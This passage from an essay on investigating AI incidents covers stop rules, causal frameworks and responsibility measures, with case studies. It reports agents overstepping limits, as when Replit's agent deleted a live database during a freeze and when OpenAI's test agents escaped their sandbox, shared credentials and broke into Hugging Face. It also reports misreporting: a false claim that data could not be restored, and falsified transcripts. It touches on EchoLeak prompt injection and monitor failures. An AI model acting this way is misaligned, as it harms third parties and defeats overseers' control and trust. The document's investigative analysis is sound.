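| The retailer had dropped staff approval for refunds under $200. | Retailer |
| Someone on a bargain-hunting forum had posted the wording that worked. | Forum's owners |

The top four form a chain. To test the link closest to the refunds, the investigators can do something that is impossible with a ship's crew and run the same conversation again. They run it 100 times with the false claim and 100 times without. The agent pays in 80 of the runs with the claim and in 8 of the others. If the claim never makes the agent less willing to pay, it made the difference in this share of the payments:

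(80 − 8) / 80 = 0.9

The other links depend more on judgement. The model accepts false claims in other companies' products too, but the retailer had also told its agent to "keep customers happy", so the investigators put the link from the model's tendency to the agent's behaviour at 0.8. They put the training link at 0.75, based on the developer's published description of its methods. They settle on 0.6 for the race with a rival, for which they have only launch dates and an interview with a former employee.

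Each figure is conditional on the links closer to the refunds being correct, so the investigators can multiply the figures to find the support for the whole chain.

| Cause | Support for its link | Support for the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent believed the claims | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Model's tendency to accept claims | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Rewards in training | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Race with a rival | 0.6 | 0.32 |

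Every link is more likely than not, but the chain as a whole probably does not reach the race with a rival. (The race could still have contributed by another route, for instance by cutting the time for testing, which would need its own chain.)

An investigator following the ATSB would accept the rewards in training and stop there, because the next link, at 0.6, is below the bureau's threshold. An investigator who wanted the whole chain to be more likely than not would stop at the same place, but the two standards agree only because of these numbers. If the link to training had been 0.68, the bureau would still have accepted it, but support for the chain would have dropped to 0.49. An investigator using Hopkins's standard would accept the race with a rival and go on to look for its cause.

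The common stop rules scatter the endings more widely.

| Stop rule | Where the inquiry might end | Likely recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar explanation | Customers fooled the agent | Tell the agent to be careful |
| Available remedy | Missing date check | Add the check |
| Responsible party | Dropped staff approval | Discipline the manager who dropped it |
| Limit of the organisation's authority | The retailer's own tool, page and approval rule | Repair all three |
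| End of a checklist | The model's tendency, if the list has no heading for training | Try another model |
| Evidence runs out | Rewards in training | Ask the developer for its records |

Few remedies for this incident would be better than adding the date check, which would have stopped all 340 refunds. But the same agent may also accept customers' unverified claims that a parcel never arrived, which a date check would not prevent. The retailer therefore has a reason to investigate the model's tendency to accept customers' claims even after finding an effective repair.

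### A combined stop rule

None of these rules is enough alone. The terms of reference for the deleted archive combined a condition about evidence with one about recommendations, and the rule works better with a third condition. An investigator should keep tracing causes as long as the evidence supports the next link, some party could act on the answer, and the answer could change the remedy.

Two-thirds is a reasonable threshold for the evidence on each link, provided the report also states how well the evidence supports the whole chain. The threshold applies after a reasonable search, because the investigator can't judge how strong a link is without looking for evidence.

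Asking whether "some party" could act keeps the inquiry from stopping at causes within the retailer. The ATSB similarly advises its investigators to continue, budget permitting, as long as they keep finding significant problems that someone could practicably address. The investigators weigh the risk against the cost and availability of a remedy. For example, a small railway may be unable to afford automatic train protection, so there is usually little point in finding that it should have bought it.

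Almost any answer could conceivably change something, so investigators can tighten the condition about remedies by writing down two plausible answers and the recommendation that would follow from each. If the developer's rewards made the model too trusting, the developer should change them, which would help every company using the model. If the retailer's instruction to keep customers happy was responsible, the retailer should rewrite it. These recommendations differ, so the question is worth pursuing. But investigators would still recommend changing the rewards and testing the model with false claims whether the developer chose those rewards because of a rival or for some other reason. They can therefore stop tracing causes before they reach the race with a rival, even if they later find better evidence for it.

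Under the rule, they also follow some of the shorter lines further. They ask why the payment tool did not check dates and learn that the retailer had built it for human staff, who could see the date on their screens. The retailer may have given its agent other tools with the same gap, so they also recommend checking them all. They stop at the forum post. Its timing suggests that it made the losses much larger, but customers could share the same trick elsewhere, and the retailer needs the same repairs whoever wrote the post.

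### Objections to the rule

One objection, from the Queensland coroner, is that the numbers are too precise. Nobody can reliably distinguish a likelihood of 0.75 from one of 0.65, yet the lower figure would put the link to training below the threshold and reduce support for the chain to 0.47. Investigators should therefore give a range when they are unsure. If a link falls near the threshold and a few more interviews might settle it, they should do the interviews.

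Lockhart River's regulator would object that a long chain can still implicate a party on weak grounds. Five links at 0.67 would each pass, but together they give:

0.67⁵ ≈ 0.14

That is about one chance in seven, and a newspaper might still report that the party at the far end of the chain "contributed to the incident". Investigators can help prevent this by publishing the support for the whole chain and by wording their findings carefully. The ATSB acknowledges that for some remote factors, investigators can say only that the accident "may" not have happened without them.

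Investigators who test each link separately can also miss a combination of causes. Deleting the old help page would not have prevented the refund for the coat, and neither would making the agent more sceptical, but the retailer could have prevented it by doing both. An investigator who considered each change alone might drop both causes. Before dropping a cause, investigators should check whether it belongs to a set that was sufficient for the event.

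More seriously, a developer can weaken the evidence for a link, and so end the inquiry early, by withholding its training records. Investigators should report the refusal and distinguish links that the evidence contradicts from links they could not test.

The rule also seems to favour causes that people already know how to fix, the same worry raised about the Swedish investigators who stopped at "preventable causes". The ATSB makes an exception for intolerable risks, which its investigators may report even when the organisation concerned has no practicable remedy. They can also mention a wider condition as background without making it a finding. In one ATSB example, an industry-wide shortage of training pilots helps to explain one airline's poor training.

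### Recording what remains unresolved

Investigators should give causes beyond the stopping point more than a sentence of background, because someone may be able to study them later. For the race with a rival, they could record the suspected link, its support of 0.6, the reason they stopped and the evidence that would confirm or rule out the link, such as the developer's planning documents. They should list the race as unresolved, not as a contributing cause.

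One such entry proves very little, but the same suspicion may appear in other reports. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, a study of engineering failures, notes that accidents in different industries have had similar causes. If 40 retailers report that their agents overpaid customers, a researcher could find out how many of those agents used models that developers had released in a race with a rival.

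The researcher would also need to look at agents that had not overpaid anyone. Suppose 30 of the 40 agents in the incident reports used such models, compared with 200 of 400 agents without an incident. The odds that an agent used one would be three times as high in the incident group:

(30 / 10) / (200 / 200) = 3

That would justify looking more closely at how developers behave when they are racing, though the retailers might also differ in other ways. If the figure for agents without an incident were 300 of 400, the odds would be the same in both groups. Reason's objection would apply, and investigators would have little reason to keep investigating the race.

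## Dividing causes among model, developer, deployer and user

After testing each link and deciding where to stop, an investigator has a list of causes, but few people will act on it unless it includes who controlled each one. In the refund case, the developer, the retailer and the customers all contributed. If the investigator wrote only that "the agent paid 340 invalid refunds", each of them could assume the problem was somebody else's.

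### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, divides causes into three kinds. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it. They include its training, its system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request) and its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools). Contextual factors, such as a vague request or a tool with too many permissions, are specific to the job. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the job. Ezell and colleagues use the term only for observable behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

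| Kind of cause | Example from the deleted archive | Evidence that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The developer rewarded finished tasks in training. | System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factor | The access key allowed permanent deletion. | The user's prompts, material the agent read, information about its tools |
| Cognitive error | The agent treated files with the same name as copies. | Reasoning traces (text the model wrote while working), responses and actions |

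Reasoning traces and records of actions also help to test the other two kinds of cause.

An agent can make a cognitive error in observation, understanding, decision-making or execution, and the remedy depends on the stage. If the archive agent never saw that files with the same name had different contents, the filing company could give it a tool that compares them, but the tool would not help if the agent had that information and deleted the files anyway.

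Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak to show how easily missing evidence can leave such a question open. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Public information showed that the scaffolding had not caught the instructions, but not whether Copilot had failed to distinguish them from the user's own requests or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need the logs and reasoning traces to find out.

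Different parties hold the evidence for the three kinds of cause. The office manager knows what she asked for, the filing company has the scaffolding logs, and the developer has the training records. If the office manager investigated alone, she would find mostly contextual factors. The logs may also be deleted or never stored. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered to store nothing for some approved customers.

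The framework's main gap is organisational causes. Ezell and colleagues cite HFACS, which has headings for supervision and organisational influences, but they include neither in their own framework. An investigator could file the missing confirmation step under scaffolding, but would have no heading for the complaints that led the filing company to remove it or for the developer's delayed test budget.

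The three kinds of cause also don't correspond to particular parties. The access key is a contextual factor, but the storage supplier chose the default and the filing company accepted it. Ezell and colleagues describe the system prompt as something the developer provides, though a deployer such as the retailer often writes its own. The framework is a good list of things to check inside and around an agent, but investigators need a separate step to find out who was in charge of each.

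### Four questions for every cause

For each cause, the investigator should establish who controlled it, what that party knew and could have done, and what evidence supports those answers.

More than one party may have controlled the same cause. The storage supplier could have changed its default key, and the filing company could have asked for a narrower one, so the key needs two entries. The supplier may have known from support requests that customers were losing files. The filing company could have learned what the key allowed by reading the supplier's instructions. The supplier might have had to warn customers for months before changing the default, while the filing company could have replaced its own key in an afternoon. The evidence would include the supplier's support records and the instructions as they stood on the day the company set up the key.

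A party should be considered in control of a condition only if it was actually able to change it before the loss. A contract may make the user responsible for supervising an agent even though the product shows nothing until the job is over. The clause records what the user agreed to, but it is poor evidence that they were able to supervise the agent.

A party that had control but could not reasonably have known about the danger should receive a recommendation without criticism. If a party knew about the danger but could not change it, the investigator should ask whom it told. For example, the filing company's on-call engineer might have complained about the number of alerts to a manager who had the authority to change the threshold.

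The investigator should also note who supplied the evidence. If the only evidence that a user dismissed a warning comes from the company that designed the warning, the report should say so. If nobody can answer one of the questions, the investigator can enter "not established."

The procedure works best when the investigator applies it to every party, including the one that ordered the inquiry. A required row for the user would have made it obvious that Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion left out his own company.

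### Why "the model did it" is only a description

Saying that an agent ignored its instructions, like saying that the lorry's brakes failed, may be accurate, but an investigator still has to find out who could have changed the behaviour or limited the damage. A developer can change a model's training, and a deployer can choose another model, rewrite the system prompt or withhold a dangerous permission. The model can't make any of these changes itself between customers' jobs.

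Ezell and colleagues place cognitive errors closest to the incident and attribute them to system and contextual factors. An inquiry that ends with a cognitive error therefore stops just before the causes people can act on.

Investigators must still record the model-level cause. If the filing company restores its confirmation step, its customers will be safer, but 50 other companies may use the same model without such a step. The developer can warn them only if somebody reports the behaviour. The developer may later be able to trace the behaviour to a particular part of training, but will need an accurate description of what happened.

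Investigators can often test whether the model made a difference by replacing it. Suppose they copy the archive and give the same request, with the same tools and instructions, 100 times each to the original model and two others. If the models delete unique files in 62, 58 and 65 runs, the request, file names and tools probably explain most of the problem. If the figures are 62, 3 and 5, the original model has a tendency that the others largely lack. But the filing company chose that model and gave it the key to the archive, so the company's decisions would still be a cause alongside the model's tendency.

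A useful entry gives the exact model version, the settings, the conditions and how often the behaviour recurred. A developer can learn much more from "deleted 9,000 files after comparing only their names" than from "acted carelessly". The entry can quote the reasoning trace, but Ezell and colleagues caution that traces do not always match the reasoning that produced an action.

### The moral crumple zone

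The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame for an accident and so protect the system and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator is the person nearest to the accident but may have had little control over it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, with unreliable instruments. They made serious mistakes, but airlines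 had come to rely on automation that left pilots with little practice at this kind of flying.

An AI company can create a moral crumple zone with a single dialog box. Suppose an office worker has to approve 960 agent actions in an eight-hour day. She has 30 seconds for each:

8 × 3,600 / 960 = 30

If a proper check takes five minutes, she cannot do the job as described. The records will still show that a human approved every action, including the one that caused the loss. An investigator should time the check before calling her approval a cause, and then ask who set the workload.

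Investigators can also make the opposite error and excuse a reckless user. Suppose a customer reads a clear warning, declines a safer setting, turns off an agent's confirmations, gives it an administrator's password and leaves it running overnight. The deployer might have been wrong to let customers turn off confirmations. But the customer had control, knew the danger and could easily have avoided it, so the report should list the customer's choice as a contributing cause. If it doesn't, other customers won't learn from it how to use the agent safely.

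Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Tempe crash, partly fits Elish's description, since prosecutors charged her but not Uber, which had contributed to her inattention. But her phone had also distracted her from the road. A fair and accurate account would include her role without treating it as the whole explanation.

### Can an investigator calculate each party's share?

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure responsibility in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They start from the observation that some causes are closer to being decisive than others. To measure a cause, the investigator counts the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. If that number is k, then:

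degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Their example is a vote among 11 people. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters was decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so k is 5 and each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

The refund for the 60-day-old coat works the same way. The false claim or the old help page alone was enough to make the agent pay, and either a date check or staff approval would have stopped the payment.

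| Cause | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | 1 (remove the help page) | 1/2 |
| Old help page | 1 (remove the false claim) | 1/2 |
| No date check | 0 | 1 |
| No staff approval | 0 | 1 |

The degrees add up to 3, which is not an error, because different safeguards could have prevented the same loss. The date check and staff approval would each have prevented the whole refund.

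An investigator who wants percentages could divide each figure by 3, which gives the missing date check 33%. Suppose the retailer then discovers that somebody had switched off a fraud filter that would also have blocked the refund. The total rises to 4 and the date check's share falls to 25%, even though adding the check would still have prevented the entire loss. Percentages that sum to 100 make every known failure look smaller whenever someone finds another, and give each party a reason to look for failures elsewhere. Readers may make the same mistake without calculating percentages, since Carro and Lagnado's participants attributed less causation to the user when a developer was also involved.

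Chockler and Halpern's measure does not force degrees of responsibility to add up to a fixed total, but it has other problems. If the agent had opened five outdated help pages instead of one, the false claim's degree of responsibility would be 1/6, even though the customer told the same lie. The result also depends on which facts the investigator chooses to count separately.

The measure also ignores what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern deal with this through a second one, the degree of blame, which averages a party's responsibility over the situations it thought possible. Suppose the manager who dropped staff approval had been 90% sure that the payment tool checked dates. If it had, dropping approval would have done no harm. The manager's degree of blame is:

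(0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.1

That seems lenient if the manager could have learned the truth by asking an engineer for five minutes. The investigator can instead use the probabilities a competent manager would have assigned after asking, but then the calculation again depends on a judgement about what people should have known.

For most reports, k is the useful part. "This change alone would have prevented the refund" and "this change would have worked only together with another" are both easy to understand, and neither implies a share. Courts may have to divide a sum of money among several parties, and percentages are reasonable for that, but an investigator should not use them to measure what caused the incident.

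### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. On the ninth day, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing without his permission. The agent later produced a message saying that it had panicked when it got empty results from the database. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

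Lemkin posted about this on X as it happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. The company began separating customers' development databases from their live ones that weekend. Masad also said it was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change code.

Lemkin was the user and Replit the deployer. Replit's agent relied largely on Anthropic's Claude models, so Anthropic was probably the developer. The table below applies the four questions to this incident.

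| Party | Contributing or suspected cause | What it knew | What it could have done | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Ran a destructive command during a freeze | Its input included Lemkin's instructions | Nothing by itself; see the other rows | Lemkin's screenshots; full logs needed |
| Developer (probably Anthropic) | Training may have left the model prone to override a clear prohibition | Agents sometimes break instructions | Train and test for obedience to a freeze | Weak without repeat runs |
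| Deployer (Replit) | Let the agent change a live database and offered no enforceable freeze | Agents make mistakes | Separate the databases | Strong: Masad's statements and the repair |
| User (Lemkin) | Kept using the agent with live data after earlier trouble | It had already made unwanted changes and invented data | Stop, or keep the real records elsewhere | Lemkin's own posts |

The deployer's row matters most for prevention. If the databases had been separate, the same model could have run the same command for the same user without touching the live records. Replit had the authority to separate them and began doing so within days.

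Lemkin's row is harder to weigh. He had seen the agent disregard instructions, and he could have stopped before it deleted anything. But his freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and he complained that the product gave him no way to enforce it. Concluding that he should have supervised the agent better would put him in a moral crumple zone. His decision to continue still belongs in the report because other users can learn from it.

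An investigator should repeat the job on a copy of the database, with and without the empty results, and try other models in Replit's scaffolding, rather than accept "panic" as the explanation for the command. If all the models broke the freeze, Replit would have the most to fix. If only the original model did, Anthropic would need to know.

The false statement about restoring the data should have its own entry. It came too late to cause the deletion, but it could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it. Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, which is a contextual factor that is easy to fix.

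Nine months later, a Claude model in Cursor deleted PocketOS's live database, again despite instructions against destructive actions. The deployer and the route to the data were different this time. Two incidents are weak evidence that the models share a tendency, because programmers use Claude models heavily. But if both reports had recorded only the missing safeguards, an investigator could not ask whether such a tendency exists.

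### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, since it trained the model and ran the product. The dispute is therefore largely about the company's decisions and the user's conduct.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents' claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They also name OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors as defendants. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents argue that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations and send messages to human reviewers. They say it used this technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. These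 claims concern control, knowledge and available alternatives, much like the entries in the Replit table.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT did not cause the death and had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025). It also said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it. OpenAI added that if anything could be called a cause, the harm was "caused or contributed to, directly and proximately, in whole or in part" by Adam's misuse of the product (quoted in Futurism). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (quoted in Gizmodo).

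Both documents are arguments by parties to a lawsuit. A defendant that omits a defence from its answer may lose the right to raise it, so OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to list every possible cause. The evidence was also selective at first. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint had quoted only parts of the chats, that these parts needed more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

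Several of the claims are compatible. It can be true both that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that OpenAI never stopped the conversations. The count also needs context, as the number of alerts did in the case of the filing company's engineer. An investigator would want to know how many of Adam's messages showed that he was in danger, and how ChatGPT responded to the others.

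Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant, but they don't conclusively support either side. They could have made him more vulnerable to a harmful conversation, but he might also have died without one. Investigators could replay his messages to the same model and measure how often it gives a dangerous reply. They have no comparable way to learn what Adam would have done after a different reply, so any finding about his death will be less certain than one about ChatGPT's behaviour.

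The misuse argument should be judged by the same test as the reckless customer's conduct. That customer was an adult who understood a clear warning and had an easy alternative, whereas a distressed 16-year-old had much less control. In its answer, OpenAI also described the use as unforeseeable, although the rules it accused Adam of breaking included a ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm. A company that writes such a rule has foreseen the danger, at least in general terms. The family's claims raise the question of whether OpenAI did enough about it.

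The case is still pending. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge joined it with 11 others, over Matthew Raine's opposition, and paused them all until a trial judge took over (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs in August, MLex reported (*San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Focal News reported that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026 (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Swift wrote that the litigation could last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

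Joining the cases may produce better evidence about causes at the developer. The lawyers who asked the San Francisco Superior Court to coordinate the first eight said the cases involved the same version of the same product. They alleged shared design features, including a persistent memory and a tendency to affirm users' emotions. If the court obtains records on those features, experts could compare the plaintiffs' conversations with those of similar users who came to no harm, which one family's transcripts would not allow.

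A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software that way. The answer will affect how far the court has to trace causes. Under strict product liability, the families can win by proving that a defective design contributed to the harm, without proving that anyone was careless. If they have only a negligence claim, they will also have to show what people at OpenAI knew and what a reasonable company would have done.

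## Three accounts of one incident: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, set up the test and assigned the tasks, so it was the developer, deployer and user. The three main accounts of the incident stop tracing its causes at different points, even though having one company in all three roles should have made the causes easier to divide.

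The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents could still reach Artifactory, a JFrog program that supplied their software packages. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet from 8 July, and also used it as a message board. Between 10 and 13 July they used credentials they had found online and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on 41 of its production machines and copy four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this.

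Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so.

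### What each account covered

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and followed it with a longer timeline on 27 July. The timeline covers roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI released its technical report on the same day as an outside review, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the reviewers work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

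| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 9 to 13 July | 20 April to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the evidence from 7 July onward |
| Access | Its own logs | Its own logs, staff, and training and test records | Six days on site, about 1,300 agent transcripts, a copy of the main message board, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Who could redact | Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI, except for the general scope and terms of the review |
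| Left out | The model behind the attack, which was still unknown | Why staff responded to early warnings as they did | Origins in training, safeguards, the extent of the breach, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned fixes |
| Main causes named | Two flaws in how it processed datasets | Impossible tasks, persistence, messages between agents, and weak containment | Impossible tasks, the message board, and the agents' beliefs about scoring |

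Hugging Face said it had fixed "the root vulnerability", meaning the two flaws. They were the root only in the sense that Hugging Face had no authority over earlier causes. It also improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, so slow weekend alerts may have contributed, although the disclosure does not list them as a cause.

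OpenAI set the limits of the outside review. It chose 26 June as the start date because that was when a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory. If the period had started in early May, the reviewers would have had to examine the training runs in which agents first used Artifactory to communicate. The reviewers saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

On 29 July the reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. METR had earlier proposed a wider set of questions for such inquiries, including how the behaviour arose in training, which the agreement left out. OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym. The request was sensible and produced a useful answer, but it directed attention to a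 cause that OpenAI shared with the people who built the benchmark. The agreement did not cover the causes that OpenAI alone controlled, such as its safeguards and training.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review. The reviewers sent OpenAI more than 100 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and it let them publish 30. It also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

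More unusually, they disclose that they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The disclosure is to their credit, but a reader can't tell which sentences would have been different without this concern.

The reviewers' access improved considerably over three visits. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, after which the reviewers had about 285 transcripts. OpenAI later estimated that these held roughly 30% of the relevant agent activity. It invited the reviewers back twice and gave them transcripts covering slightly more than 90% of the activity on the main board. The reviewers did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts.

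### Mapping OpenAI's findings

OpenAI published a companion post with its technical report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together, the post and the report identify causes at several levels, from a flaw in a supplier's software to decisions by OpenAI's staff. The table also lists Hugging Face's flaws and shows which causes were remedied.

| Cause | Evidence that it mattered | Remedy | Left to the process review? |
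|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | No |
| Model persistence | Agents given more reasoning time joined the message board more often | Train agents to stay within their task and permissions | No |
| Messages between agents | Agents shared credentials and discoveries | Train agents to distrust unauthorised instructions | No |
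| Flaws in Artifactory | They gave agents a route to the internet | JFrog patched the software, and OpenAI removed it from the test environment | No |
| Exposed credentials | An agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset | Hugging Face replaced affected credentials and advised users to replace theirs | No |
| Flaws at Hugging Face | They let agents run commands on its machines | Hugging Face closed them | No |
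| No monitoring of the agents' reasoning in these tests | OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alarm over a day before the breach | Monitor all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools | No |
| The alert of 27 June | Staff let the test run continue | Clearer rules on when to pause | Yes, for the reasons behind the decision |
| Tests resumed on 7 July | The attack came from the new runs | Clearer rules on who may approve a restart | Yes, for the reasons behind the decision |

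The part played by JFrog, the supplier, is well documented. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, reports that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. But some flaws in Artifactory were unknown before the agents found them. If JFrog had fixed one of them earlier, the agents might have found another, as they did after OpenAI blocked their first route in early July.

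The evidence about impossible tasks is stronger than it first appears. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up than one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents with unsolved tasks also kept working for longer, so they had more time to find the board. That would make persistence part of the explanation, but it would not rule out the impossible tasks as a cause. Some of the unsolved tasks may also have been solvable. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators think 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way.

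OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents, but its own timeline makes that description hard to accept. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, and OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a file it could not reach left a note asking other agents for it. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet with help from such notes, and some had used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack, but it shows that something very close to the "unexpected" combination had occurred six weeks earlier.

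The difference affects the remedy. If the combination was a fluke, OpenAI could reasonably concentrate on the test environment. If training had encouraged the behaviour for weeks, better containment would leave the same tendency in the model. OpenAI's retrospective review found that agents probed their surroundings and shared data without permission more often as one of the relevant training runs went on. OpenAI's plans include changes to training, so they fit the second explanation better than the idea that the combination was "rare".

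OpenAI's claim about monitoring also needs some caution, because it depends on monitors that exist now. After the incident, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour for its retrospective reviews. If the deployed monitors include those improvements, OpenAI tested them on the same incident it had used to improve them. A fairer test would use the monitor as it was on 7 July and count its false alarms.

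OpenAI also found that its standard product instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It calls the experiments preliminary and does not name the model it tested. The result may not apply to the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had stopped using that model by 25 July.

### The alert and the restart

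On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and took it offline, and on 5 July responders found that somebody had gained administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC that night.

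The restart clearly passes the but-for test, since the attack came from the runs that followed it. The decision on 27 June is less clear. Stopping that run would not by itself have prevented the attack, because the July agents built a new message board from scratch within two days. Stopping it would have mattered if that had led OpenAI to investigate the earlier message board and keep the tests off until it had dealt with what it found.

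OpenAI says that an internal team observed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The responders on 27 June also knew about a board. Yet the board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response to the July outage. The information therefore failed to reach them at least twice. The report does not explain why, or state what the May team told anyone, what the June responders wrote down, or whether the people who approved the restart had seen any record from either group.

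News coverage blurred some of these distinctions. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) says that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The summary line of *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. In OpenAI's report, the late-May observation and the decision to let a test continue are a month apart. If different people were involved, a reader who combines the two events will look for one reckless decision and may overlook the failure to pass information on.

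Hindsight bias is a danger here. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so an alert about network scanning could easily have an innocent explanation. An investigator could count similar alerts and arrange a blind review, as in the case of the filing company's engineer. But OpenAI's staff also identified the message board, so the investigator should ask what they thought the board meant, what rule they had for stopping a test and whether they had the authority to stop it.

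OpenAI's two documents of 26 August differ slightly on the early signals. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some "could" have triggered an earlier response. The companion blog post says they "should" have, and adds that weaknesses in responding to and escalating warnings contributed to the incident. OpenAI therefore named an organisational cause in the blog post rather than the technical report, which says the company is still reviewing its processes for responding to such incidents.

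OpenAI did not publish that review in August, and it is unclear whether the findings have appeared since. The company says on its running page about the case, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This might help to explain the restart. People who treat an event as a security breach will naturally fix the vulnerability, replace the credentials and resume work, with less reason to ask why the agents tried to get out. This is only a hypothesis, which the process review could test.

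### What the agents wanted

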